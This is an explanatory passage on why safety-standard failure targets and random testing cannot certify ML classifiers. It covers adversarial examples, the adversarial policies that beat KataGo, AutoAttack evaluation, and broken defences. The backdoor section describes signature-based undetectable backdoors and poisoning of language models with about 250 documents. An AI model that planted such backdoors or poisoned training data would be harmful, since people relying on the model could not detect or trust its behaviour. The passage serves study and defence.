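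In 2020, Lohn compared these targets with the best image classifiers of the time. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, their first guess was right for somewhat under 90% of images, and the right answer was among their top five guesses for somewhat under 100%. Counting the top five guesses, they made more than one error per hundred images, which meets only SIL 1 for low-demand use, and counting only first guesses, they did not meet even that standard. For a classifier processing ten images a second, the lowest aviation grade with a numerical target, one failure in a thousand hours, would require 99.999997% accuracy. SIL 1's hourly limit would require 99.99999997%.

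Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem more than a testing problem, since a short test is enough to show that a model with a 1% error rate is not reliable enough. He conceded that the comparison might be unfair, because classifiers already outperformed people on ImageNet and engineers have spent a century designing systems that tolerate human error. Many ImageNet errors would also be harmless on the road. The scores are now six years old. But even a model that made a hundred times fewer errors would be wrong on one image in 10,000, while SIL 1 allows one error in 3.6 billion images at ten images a second.

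### Checking the published figures

The claim that safety standards require billions of samples comes from Meyers and others at Umeå University in Sweden. Their publications give several versions of it, with failure rates per second or per year. The table shows each version's limit for the least strict grade, converted to an hourly rate.

| Publication | Least strict limit, as printed | The same limit per hour | Samples needed, as printed |
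|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, continuous use | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁵ | none |
| 2023 survey | 10⁻⁹ per second | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ to 10¹² |
| 2025 thesis | 10⁻⁵ per year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | "10s of thousands", "millions" and "many many billions" |
| Paper revised in 2026 | 10⁻¹² per second | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | "billions" and more than 10¹² |

The survey, *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023), converts the hourly limits for continuous use to failures per second by dividing by 3,600 and rounding down to a power of ten. This makes the limits about three times too strict, a small error on this scale. The survey also has a column for on-demand use, running from 10⁻⁵ per second for SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. These are the numbers you get by converting the per-demand limits the same way, as if they were hourly rates. But a probability per demand can't be converted to a rate per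 second without knowing how often demands occur. Anyone who reads the column as failures per demand will think SIL 4 is 10,000 times stricter than it is.

The survey's range of 10⁷ to 10¹² samples matches the reciprocals of its limits for SIL 3 on demand and SIL 4 in continuous use. This treats a rate per second as a rate per sample, which is correct for a classifier that makes one decision a second. For such a classifier, SIL 4 takes about 10¹² samples if every error is dangerous. The survey's figure for life-threatening failures under ISO 26262, 10⁻⁹ per second, is too lenient. It equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 360 times the limit for grade D.

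In his thesis, Meyers gives the ranges that IEC 61508 sets per hour for continuous use, but labels them as failures per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this makes each limit 8,760 times stricter. At ten decisions a second, even the least strict grade would take 10¹⁴ samples. The thesis also attaches the ranges to four risk classes, from "unacceptable" for class I to "acceptable" for class IV. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives risk classes as an example of how to classify accidents, and they are separate from SILs. SIL 1 is acceptable for a function that needs to reduce a risk only about tenfold.

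The most recent version is in *Survival of the Cheapest* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026), which describes 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ failures per second as the weakest safety-critical threshold. In the standard, the weakest limit for continuous use is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ failures per second, for SIL 1, and 10⁻¹² is close to the limit for SIL 4. The paper's two sample counts fit different grades. At one decision per second, SIL 1 takes about a billion samples and SIL 4 about a trillion.

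So "billions" is a reasonable estimate for a classifier that runs continuously, makes one to ten decisions a second, and must meet SIL 1, if every error is dangerous. It is far too high for a low-demand function and far too low for SIL 4 under the same assumptions. Even with the errors in the units corrected, ordinary test sets are too small for continuous use, because 10,000 images fall short of the lowest of these continuous-use requirements by a factor of 100,000.

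The survey is also wrong that every component must meet the target in isolation. That would rule out relying on a second system to catch the classifier's errors, and it conflicts with Lohn's account of how engineers combine weaker components. The survey also calls the sample counts "legally required", but IEC 61508 has no such requirement, because it handles software differently from hardware.

### Random and systematic failures

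For hardware, engineers mostly meet the targets by calculation. Suppose a safety valve sticks on average once in 500,000 hours, and staff discover this only by testing it. With yearly tests, the probability that the valve is stuck rises from zero just after a test to about 0.0175 just before the next, and averages 0.0088, within the range for SIL 2. With monthly tests, the average drops to 0.0007, within the range for SIL 3. The valve's failure rate comes from records of similar valves, so engineers don't have to test this one thousands of times.

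A classifier that misreads snow-covered stop signs has had that fault since it was installed and will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same picture, so monthly tests would not help. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that comes from a mistake in specification or design, and classes all software failures as systematic. Lundteigen notes that engineers can't always include such faults in reliability calculations.

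The numerical targets therefore concern random hardware failures, and Ladkin points out that the standard sets no explicit ones for software. Instead, it prescribes how to develop software, with recommended methods for each SIL. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, report that for the high levels it highly recommends formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They also report that it does not recommend AI techniques, and conclude that it cannot be applied to the verification of neural networks. A manufacturer with 10¹³ flawless test results would still not have followed the prescribed methods. (Newer standards deal with machine learning directly.)

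Similarly, the aviation software standard DO-178C, which Lohn quotes, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* rejects the further claim, made by some engineers, that statistics cannot apply at all to software failures if they are systematic. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but that input may arrive at random times. So a classifier can have a failure rate even though it always gives the same answer to the same picture.

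Ladkin and Littlewood argue that IEC 61508 should do more with such failure rates. A safety function can't meet its target unless its software is reliable enough, so the software needs a target too. Yet the standard does not require anyone to show that the software meets that target. They think companies should routinely show this, but they know of very few cases where one has. On this view, the Umeå group is wrong about what the standard requires but right that somebody should demonstrate the failure rate.

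A technical objection to judging a classifier by the low-demand scale is that the scale measures average unavailability, the share of time during which equipment can't act, as when a valve is stuck. Software that restarts properly after each demand is always available, yet it can still give a wrong answer. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* concludes that the software's rate of wrong answers can't strictly be compared with unavailability. But a note to the standard's definition also includes failures caused by the demand itself, and missing a fire seems close enough to such a failure for the comparison to be useful.

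### What IEC 61508 says about statistical testing

Annex D in Part 7 of the standard gives guidance rather than requirements on statistical testing. It covers only pre-developed software, which already has a history of use. According to exida's *Determining Software Safety*, the annex describes itself as "initial guidelines" for people competent in statistics. It applies the same kind of mathematics as the zero-failure test to operating records.

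Ladkin and Littlewood began their work after an industry client asked how to apply the annex, which they found too sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told them that many developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a SIL. Their main example is a company wanting to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function. The company has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, three times what SIL 3 needs at 95% confidence.

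The calculation requires independent trials, but an operating system carries information from one moment to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore count each run of the system, from startup to shutdown, as one trial. Each trial has a long sequence of inputs that will probably never occur again, so nobody can show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones. They consider the method practically unusable for operating systems, although Ladkin notes that the annex calls it particularly appropriate for them.

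An image classifier avoids this problem if its answer for each picture does not depend on earlier ones. It may have more trouble meeting another of their conditions, that somebody has detected and recorded every failure. An operating system crash is hard to overlook, but a car can miss a stop sign on an empty road and drive on with nothing unusual in its log. Someone would have to check the video to find the failure.

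The records must also match the operational profile, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match be exact. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maintainers know the combination and leave maintenance sessions out of the operating history, so a customer could see records of hundreds of millions of hours without a failure. If the combination sometimes occurs by accident in the customer's own system, the software will sometimes fail there. A malicious insider who knew the combination could make the software fail almost continuously.

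## Why random test inputs miss what an attacker finds

How often a model errs on random inputs and how often an attacker can make it err are separate quantities. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, define both. Draw an input x at random from the operational profile, write f(x) for the model's answer and f\*(x) for the right one, and let ε\* be the perturbation limit. Then:

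error rate = P( f(x) ≠ f\*(x) )

worst-case error rate = P( f(x′) ≠ f\*(x′) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε\* )

The worst-case error rate is the share of inputs that have an error within the attacker's reach. If the limit is zero, it equals the ordinary error rate, and it can only grow as the limit grows. (Most experiments instead count alterations that move the answer away from the original label. This comes to the same thing as long as the permitted alterations don't change the right answer.)

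A model's error rate on random inputs can be almost zero while its worst-case error rate is 100%. Suppose a model classifies every photograph correctly except when 40 particular pixels all have even brightness values. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and whether each value is odd or even is close to a coin toss, so the error occurs in about one photograph in a trillion (2⁴⁰). A test on a billion random photographs would miss it 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who knows the 40 pixels can cause the error in any photograph by changing about half of them by one step of brightness, which nobody would notice.

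### Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions

The pixel example is contrived. With inputs made of many numbers, though, something similar can happen wherever the errors are.

If an input consists of 10,000 independent numbers drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the squares of those numbers average about 1 and add up to about 10,000. The input's length, meaning its straight-line distance from the origin, is therefore close to 100. Two random inputs are typically about 141 apart.

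Now suppose the model's errors have total probability μ. A theorem from the 1970s, Gaussian isoperimetry, gives a minimum for the share of inputs that lie within distance ε of an error:

share within ε of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If μ is one in a million, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −4.75. Setting ε to 4.75 makes the sum zero, and Φ(0) is one half. So at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 4.75 of an error, which is less than a twentieth of the inputs' length. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

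| Error rate | At least half of inputs have an error within | At least 99% of inputs have an error within |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 9.36 |
| 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.52 | 9.84 |

The last row gives the error rate allowed by the strictest aviation target for a model that makes ten decisions a second, if every error is dangerous. Even a model shown to meet that target would have errors close to nearly every input. Making errors a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², increases the distance to the nearest error by less than half. For half of all inputs to be as far as 20 from any error, the error rate would have to fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹.

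The proof compares the model's errors with the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from other inputs, in which all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the model might be wrong whenever the first of the 10,000 numbers exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. Half of all inputs have a first number above zero, and raising that number by 4.75 moves them across the boundary. The other 9,999 numbers add to the input's length but not to its distance from the boundary.

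The attacker succeeds because he knows which direction to step in. A random step of the same length spreads over 10,000 directions, so it typically changes the first number by only about 0.05. In this example, adding such a step to every input raises the error rate only from 1 in a million to about 1.03 in a million.

The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, and it does not show how to find the errors that exist. Real images also aren't Gaussian. They vary a great deal in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in most others, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Prescott and colleagues extended the theorem to Gaussian distributions stretched in this way. If inputs vary ten times as much in one direction as in the standard case, errors at the far end of that direction can be ten times as far from a typical input.

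### Two spheres, and what they explain about images

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*). They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point came from, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without an error. By the zero-failure formula, that excludes error rates above 1.5 in 10 million at 95% confidence.

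The researchers then attacked the network with an algorithm that started from a random point and moved it in small steps that made the network less confident of the right answer. The algorithm moved the point back onto the sphere after every step, so every altered point was a legitimate input with the same correct label as the original. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

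Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and one error in 10 million, this limit is 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the limit, so moving errors much further away on this problem requires making far fewer of them.

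One of the designs was simple enough to check exactly. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors if every coefficient lies within a certain range. After training on a million points, it had 325 coefficients outside that range, but its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰ because the wrong coefficients nearly always cancelled out. With a constant supply of fresh training points, the design reached a perfect solution that no attack could defeat. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution and continued training, attacks succeeded after 1,000 steps. Training had reduced the average loss, as it is designed to do, but had made the worst case much worse.

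*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses a similar argument for points on a sphere, with bounds that hold for any shape of class boundary, and then covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If such bounds were tight for real photographs, no training method could make an accurate classifier resist attack without removing nearly every error.

Measurements on real images suggest that a network's errors can lie much closer to the images than its error rate requires. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the data would have allowed errors about five times as far away.

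Prescott and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They looked for a set of about 5% of the images that is hard to reach from the rest. If an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, only 6.3% of images are in the best set they found or within reach of it. So a classifier with a 5% error rate could in principle resist attack on the other 93.7%. But they define this classifier by taking the right answers and making them wrong inside the chosen set, and they concede that it may be impossible to learn from data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had used an earlier method that put the 6.3% figure at 18.1%, and it had already found a large gap in most settings between the best trained models and the geometric limit.

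The bounds therefore don't explain why such small changes fool real classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical attacks by itself. Errors lie closer to ordinary inputs than the bounds require, so there is room to train better models. But these errors are just as rare among random inputs, so their closeness doesn't help a tester find them.

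### Random noise against attacks on trained classifiers

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how well adding random noise to test images finds nearby errors. They used CIFAR-10, the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST and six classes of German traffic signs, and trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats.

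For each correctly classified image, they calculated the direction in which a small change would increase the network's loss fastest. They tried 256 step lengths in that direction and kept the shortest that changed the network's answer. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each image they had successfully attacked, with lengths up to two, five or ten times that of the successful attack. Noise counted as successful if any of the 2,000 changed the answer. The table gives medians over several pairs of classes, on test images.

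| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% |
| Attack succeeds | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
| Noise succeeds, up to 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Noise succeeds, up to 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| Noise succeeds, up to 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack changed the model's answer for nine in ten correctly classified images. More than 99.8% of those images kept the correct answer under all 2,000 random changes of up to twice the attack's length. Each model chose between two classes, which is easier than choosing among ten. The attacks were small. Sutton and colleagues allowed lengths of up to 5, but for most pairs of classes the average successful attack had a length of about 0.5 to 1.5, and the average change to a colour value was at most 1.6% of its range.

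Sutton's lecture slides, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (2024), repeat these results and show what they mean for single images. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy misclassified 4 of 2,000 noisy copies of an aeroplane picture. For a picture of a cat, it misclassified only 83 of 2,000, even though the noise changed some values by 1.6 times their full range. Sutton calls this combination of stability under noise and vulnerability to attack the "paradox of apparent stability".

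Random tests miss the inputs an attacker finds partly because, as in the Gaussian example, a random step spreads across many directions and little of it points toward the decision boundary. Suppose an input with n values lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, and the tester adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ. Sutton and colleagues proved that the noise crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). This bound falls exponentially as n grows, so the number of noisy copies the tester needs to find a crossing grows exponentially.

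However, the formula greatly exaggerates the effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the noise is ten times as long as the attack, the formula gives a probability of about one in ten million per copy, so 2,000 copies should find an error for about one image in 5,000. In the experiment, they found one for 40.57% of the images. With noise twice as long as the attack, the formula gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁹² per copy, yet the noise still caused errors on 0.17% of images. One likely reason is that the attack searched in only one direction, so the nearest error may have been closer than the attack suggested. Real decision boundaries also curve.

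The trend with input size agrees with the theory. Sutton and colleagues repeated the test on two ready-made ImageNet classifiers, whose inputs have about 150,000 values. The attack succeeded on 94.2% and 97.07% of images. Random noise ten times the size of the attack's perturbations succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4%.

They also found that random noise misses the weakness because there is a margin between the data and the decision boundary. In a theoretical model where the two classes touch at the boundary, the rate at which random noise changes the answer does not fall to zero as the dimension grows. With even a small fixed gap, the rate falls towards zero, but small perturbations chosen by an attacker still work. Training with noise on CIFAR-10 greatly reduced accuracy and barely made the networks harder to attack.

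### Perfect scores from stable and unstable networks

Perfect training and test scores do not show whether small changes to the inputs can fool a network. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a large family of data distributions, a network can make no training or test errors and still change its answer on nearly half of the data points when each is altered slightly. Another network with the same architecture also makes no errors, and its answers stay the same under alterations of that size to any of the data points. The weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. Training and testing check answers only at the data points, where both networks are right, so the scores cannot distinguish the stable network from the unstable one.

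Bastounis and colleagues' construction is artificial because it places data exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary. A small random change to those data then alters the answer with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ for an input of n values. A tester who added a little noise would find the fault immediately, whereas adding noise revealed very little in Sutton and colleagues' classifiers. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

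The theorem also shows that a network can be provably stable around every training and test point and still be unstable around a future one. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that reducing this risk would take a dataset exponentially large in n. But the probability of meeting the unstable point can be as low as 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which for CIFAR-10 images is about one in 10⁹²⁵. Random inputs would almost never trigger a failure that rare, so it matters only if an attacker can find it.

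### Go programs that lose to weak players

An attacker doesn't always need to make small alterations. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and the strongest programs have been far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the best publicly available program. Their attacker could only make legal moves. It had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's weights.

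KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit that one opponent. The first version of the attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

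The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained the attacker again. This time it found a different weakness. It led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a threat KataGo did not detect. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the attack won 72% of games.

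The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. KataGo's good results against professionals and other programs therefore did not indicate how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Wang and colleagues had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to attack, because playing against a strong opponent is already a kind of attack and KataGo had done so throughout its training. Several other top programs had versions of the same weakness.

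*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to train KataGo on hand-written examples of the ring position. The second was nine rounds of training in which the attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

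| Program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
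| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against. One new attacker beat that version in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, each defended program often lost to a new attacker, usually one using a variant of the ring that a human could handle as easily as the original. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The trick won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

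A program that has withstood every known attack may have learned to handle only those attacks. In these experiments, training against a fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as defending against them.

### Backdoors

In the earlier examples, training left the errors behind by accident. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the error and can make its trigger as rare as he likes. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of 64 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in an ordinary input. A random input contains it with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the chance that it appears anywhere in a billion random inputs is about 5 in 10¹¹. A tester who checked a million inputs a second would need about 400,000 years for an even chance of seeing it once. (The road-sign triggers described earlier are much less rare, since a sign with a yellow note on it could turn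 up in a test set by accident.)

The tester might search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that this search can be infeasible. One of its constructions uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. The key holder can change the model's answer for any input by slightly altering the input to include one. To find even one input on which the two models differ, anyone else would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

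Like random testing, a clever attack algorithm that can only query the model will not find the backdoor. The model could resist every attack a tester tries, while the person who trained it can change its answer on any input. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and her colleagues gave another construction whose backdoor stays hidden even from an observer with the full network and its training data. That construction relies on a further cryptographic assumption, and their proof covers only some simple kinds of model.

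In these constructions the attacker controls the training, but an outsider has to plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. Researchers long measured how hard that is by the share of the data the attacker must control, which was 10% in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that for large language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

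The backdoor in that study made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a certain phrase, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The study leaves open whether the result holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. If it does, collecting more training data will not weaken the attack, and an attacker who cannot control even 1% of the data may still be able to plant a backdoor.

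### The objection that nobody is attacking

These failures almost never happen unless someone looks for them. A model with an error rate of 10⁻¹² on its operational profile gets an average of one input in a trillion wrong, however close that input is to ones the model gets right. A safety target limits how often dangerous failures occur, not how close the nearest one is. A manufacturer might therefore conclude that random testing measures what matters for preventing accidents, and that worst-case error is a security concern.

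The objection is correct about probability, and the experiments support it, since noise much larger than an attack left most of Sutton and colleagues' classifiers unaffected. A worst-case measure can even mislead. A manufacturer building a machine that no outsider can influence should prefer a model that errs once in a million inputs but is easy to attack over one that errs once in a thousand but is hard to attack.

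But the conclusion holds only while the inputs keep following the operational profile, and nearby errors make departures from it more dangerous. In the Gaussian example with one error in a million, suppose every input shifts by a distance of 1, a hundredth of its length, straight toward the boundary. The error rate rises to about 87 in a million. A shift of 4.75 raises it to one half. In a random direction, the same shifts would change the error rate very little, but real changes may not behave like random ones. A new camera, a dirty lens or a redesigned sign alters many pixels in a coordinated way. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise affects image classifiers very differently from natural changes in the environment. Their noise results are therefore weak evidence about fog or glare, which a tester has to sample directly.

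A search can also turn up a model's errors when nobody is attacking it. Suppose an engineer has a program try a million bridge designs and keep the one that a model rates as strongest. Designs that the model overrates are the most likely to come first, so the model will be wrong about the chosen design far more often than about a random one. The error rate on random designs therefore understates the chance that the model is wrong about the chosen design.

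Publishing an attack can also change the operational profile. Before 2022, hardly any opponent would have built the ring that defeats KataGo. Once the attack was public, Wang and colleagues found that human experts could carry it out without a computer's help and consistently beat several top programs. Records of earlier games, though accurate, would have been useless for predicting how KataGo would do against someone who had read about the ring.

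Whether a manufacturer can assume there are no attackers depends on who has access to the model's inputs and training data. The assumption is plausible, and random testing may be enough, for a camera that watches a furnace in a locked building and uses a model the company trained on its own recordings. It is less plausible for a model that recognizes stop signs, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign on a public road.

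## Measuring accuracy under attack, and why the scores run high

Researchers usually test how well a model withstands an attacker by attacking it themselves and reporting how much of its accuracy is left. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) defines the quantity such tests try to estimate as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration within the perturbation limit. This equals one minus the worst-case error rate. Nobody can try every alteration, so the tester chooses a threat model, searches for an alteration to each test image that makes the model misclassify it, and counts the images that the model still gets right.

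*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. The best, a network called Swin-L, classified 797 correctly. An attacker who could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range made it misclassify 174 of those. It still classified the other 623 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 62.3%.

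### Searching with the gradient

The search uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss depends on the model's weights and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how the loss depends on each colour value in the image, and changes the image to raise it. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the simplest such attack in 2014, the fast gradient sign method:

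x′ = x + ε\* · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and ε\* the perturbation limit. For each colour value, the attacker checks only whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, then changes it by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the colour values, no permitted change to the image would raise it more.

Real loss functions curve, so a direction that is best at the original image may be poor a short distance away. Madry and colleagues (2017) popularised a repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD):

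xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The attacker takes a small step of size α, recalculates the gradient and steps again. If a step takes a value outside the permitted range, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest edge. With a limit of 8/255, for example, a brightness of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Attackers often start from several random points because a single search can get stuck.

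A model's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on which attack is used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a network that classified 86.36% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but scored 60.44% against the weakest attack and 48.10% in the hardest test.

### Why the score is an upper limit

When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the altered image. A failed attack shows only that this attack did not find an altered image that fools the model, and one may still exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness on the tested images, and a better attack can only lower that limit.

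Reznik and colleagues' figures show the effect. The third column is for PGD with 100 steps, and the last is for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is stronger.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

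The stronger attack lowered the scores by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points, so a tester can't correct a PGD score by subtracting a fixed amount. Testing more images reduces only the sampling error, which is about three points either way for 1,000 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 5,000 images, Swin-L scored 59.6% under AutoAttack instead of 62.3%.

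Companies have begun to use such tests. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. Engineers first decide how much the model's performance may change under a perturbation of a given strength. They then perturb the test data with a suitable tool, such as one that runs PGD and similar attacks, and the model passes if the change stays within that limit. A model can therefore pass because the engineers chose a weak attack. Industrial partners have tried the procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential.

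Siedel and colleagues also object that a score at a single limit doesn't show how much an image must be altered to cause an error. A model that fails on every image, but only when the alteration is close to the limit, scores 0%, the same as a model that fails after the slightest change. They prefer to report the average size of the smallest successful alteration. That average is also only an upper bound, because a better search might find smaller alterations.

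### Published defences that failed

A defence can make the search fail without removing any errors. For example, it might round every brightness value in an image to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. The errors remain because a tiny change to a pixel near a rounding boundary can still shift its rounded value by 32. The attacker can get around the defence by treating the rounding step as if it did nothing, but only when calculating the gradient.

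Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this substitution in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on making gradients useless, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. They overcame defences that added randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The two defences that did not hide gradients trained the model on attacked images.

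After that, researchers expected anyone who proposed a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers had generally tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails. But it does show that designers are poor judges of their own defences, perhaps because they have little reason to keep searching once their attacks stop working. Defences for language models have the same problem, and attackers who adapt succeed against them far more often than fixed sets of attacks do.

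### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that every researcher could run the same strong test without tuning it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the standard loss and the other a loss that still gives a useful gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

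According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein used the suite to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

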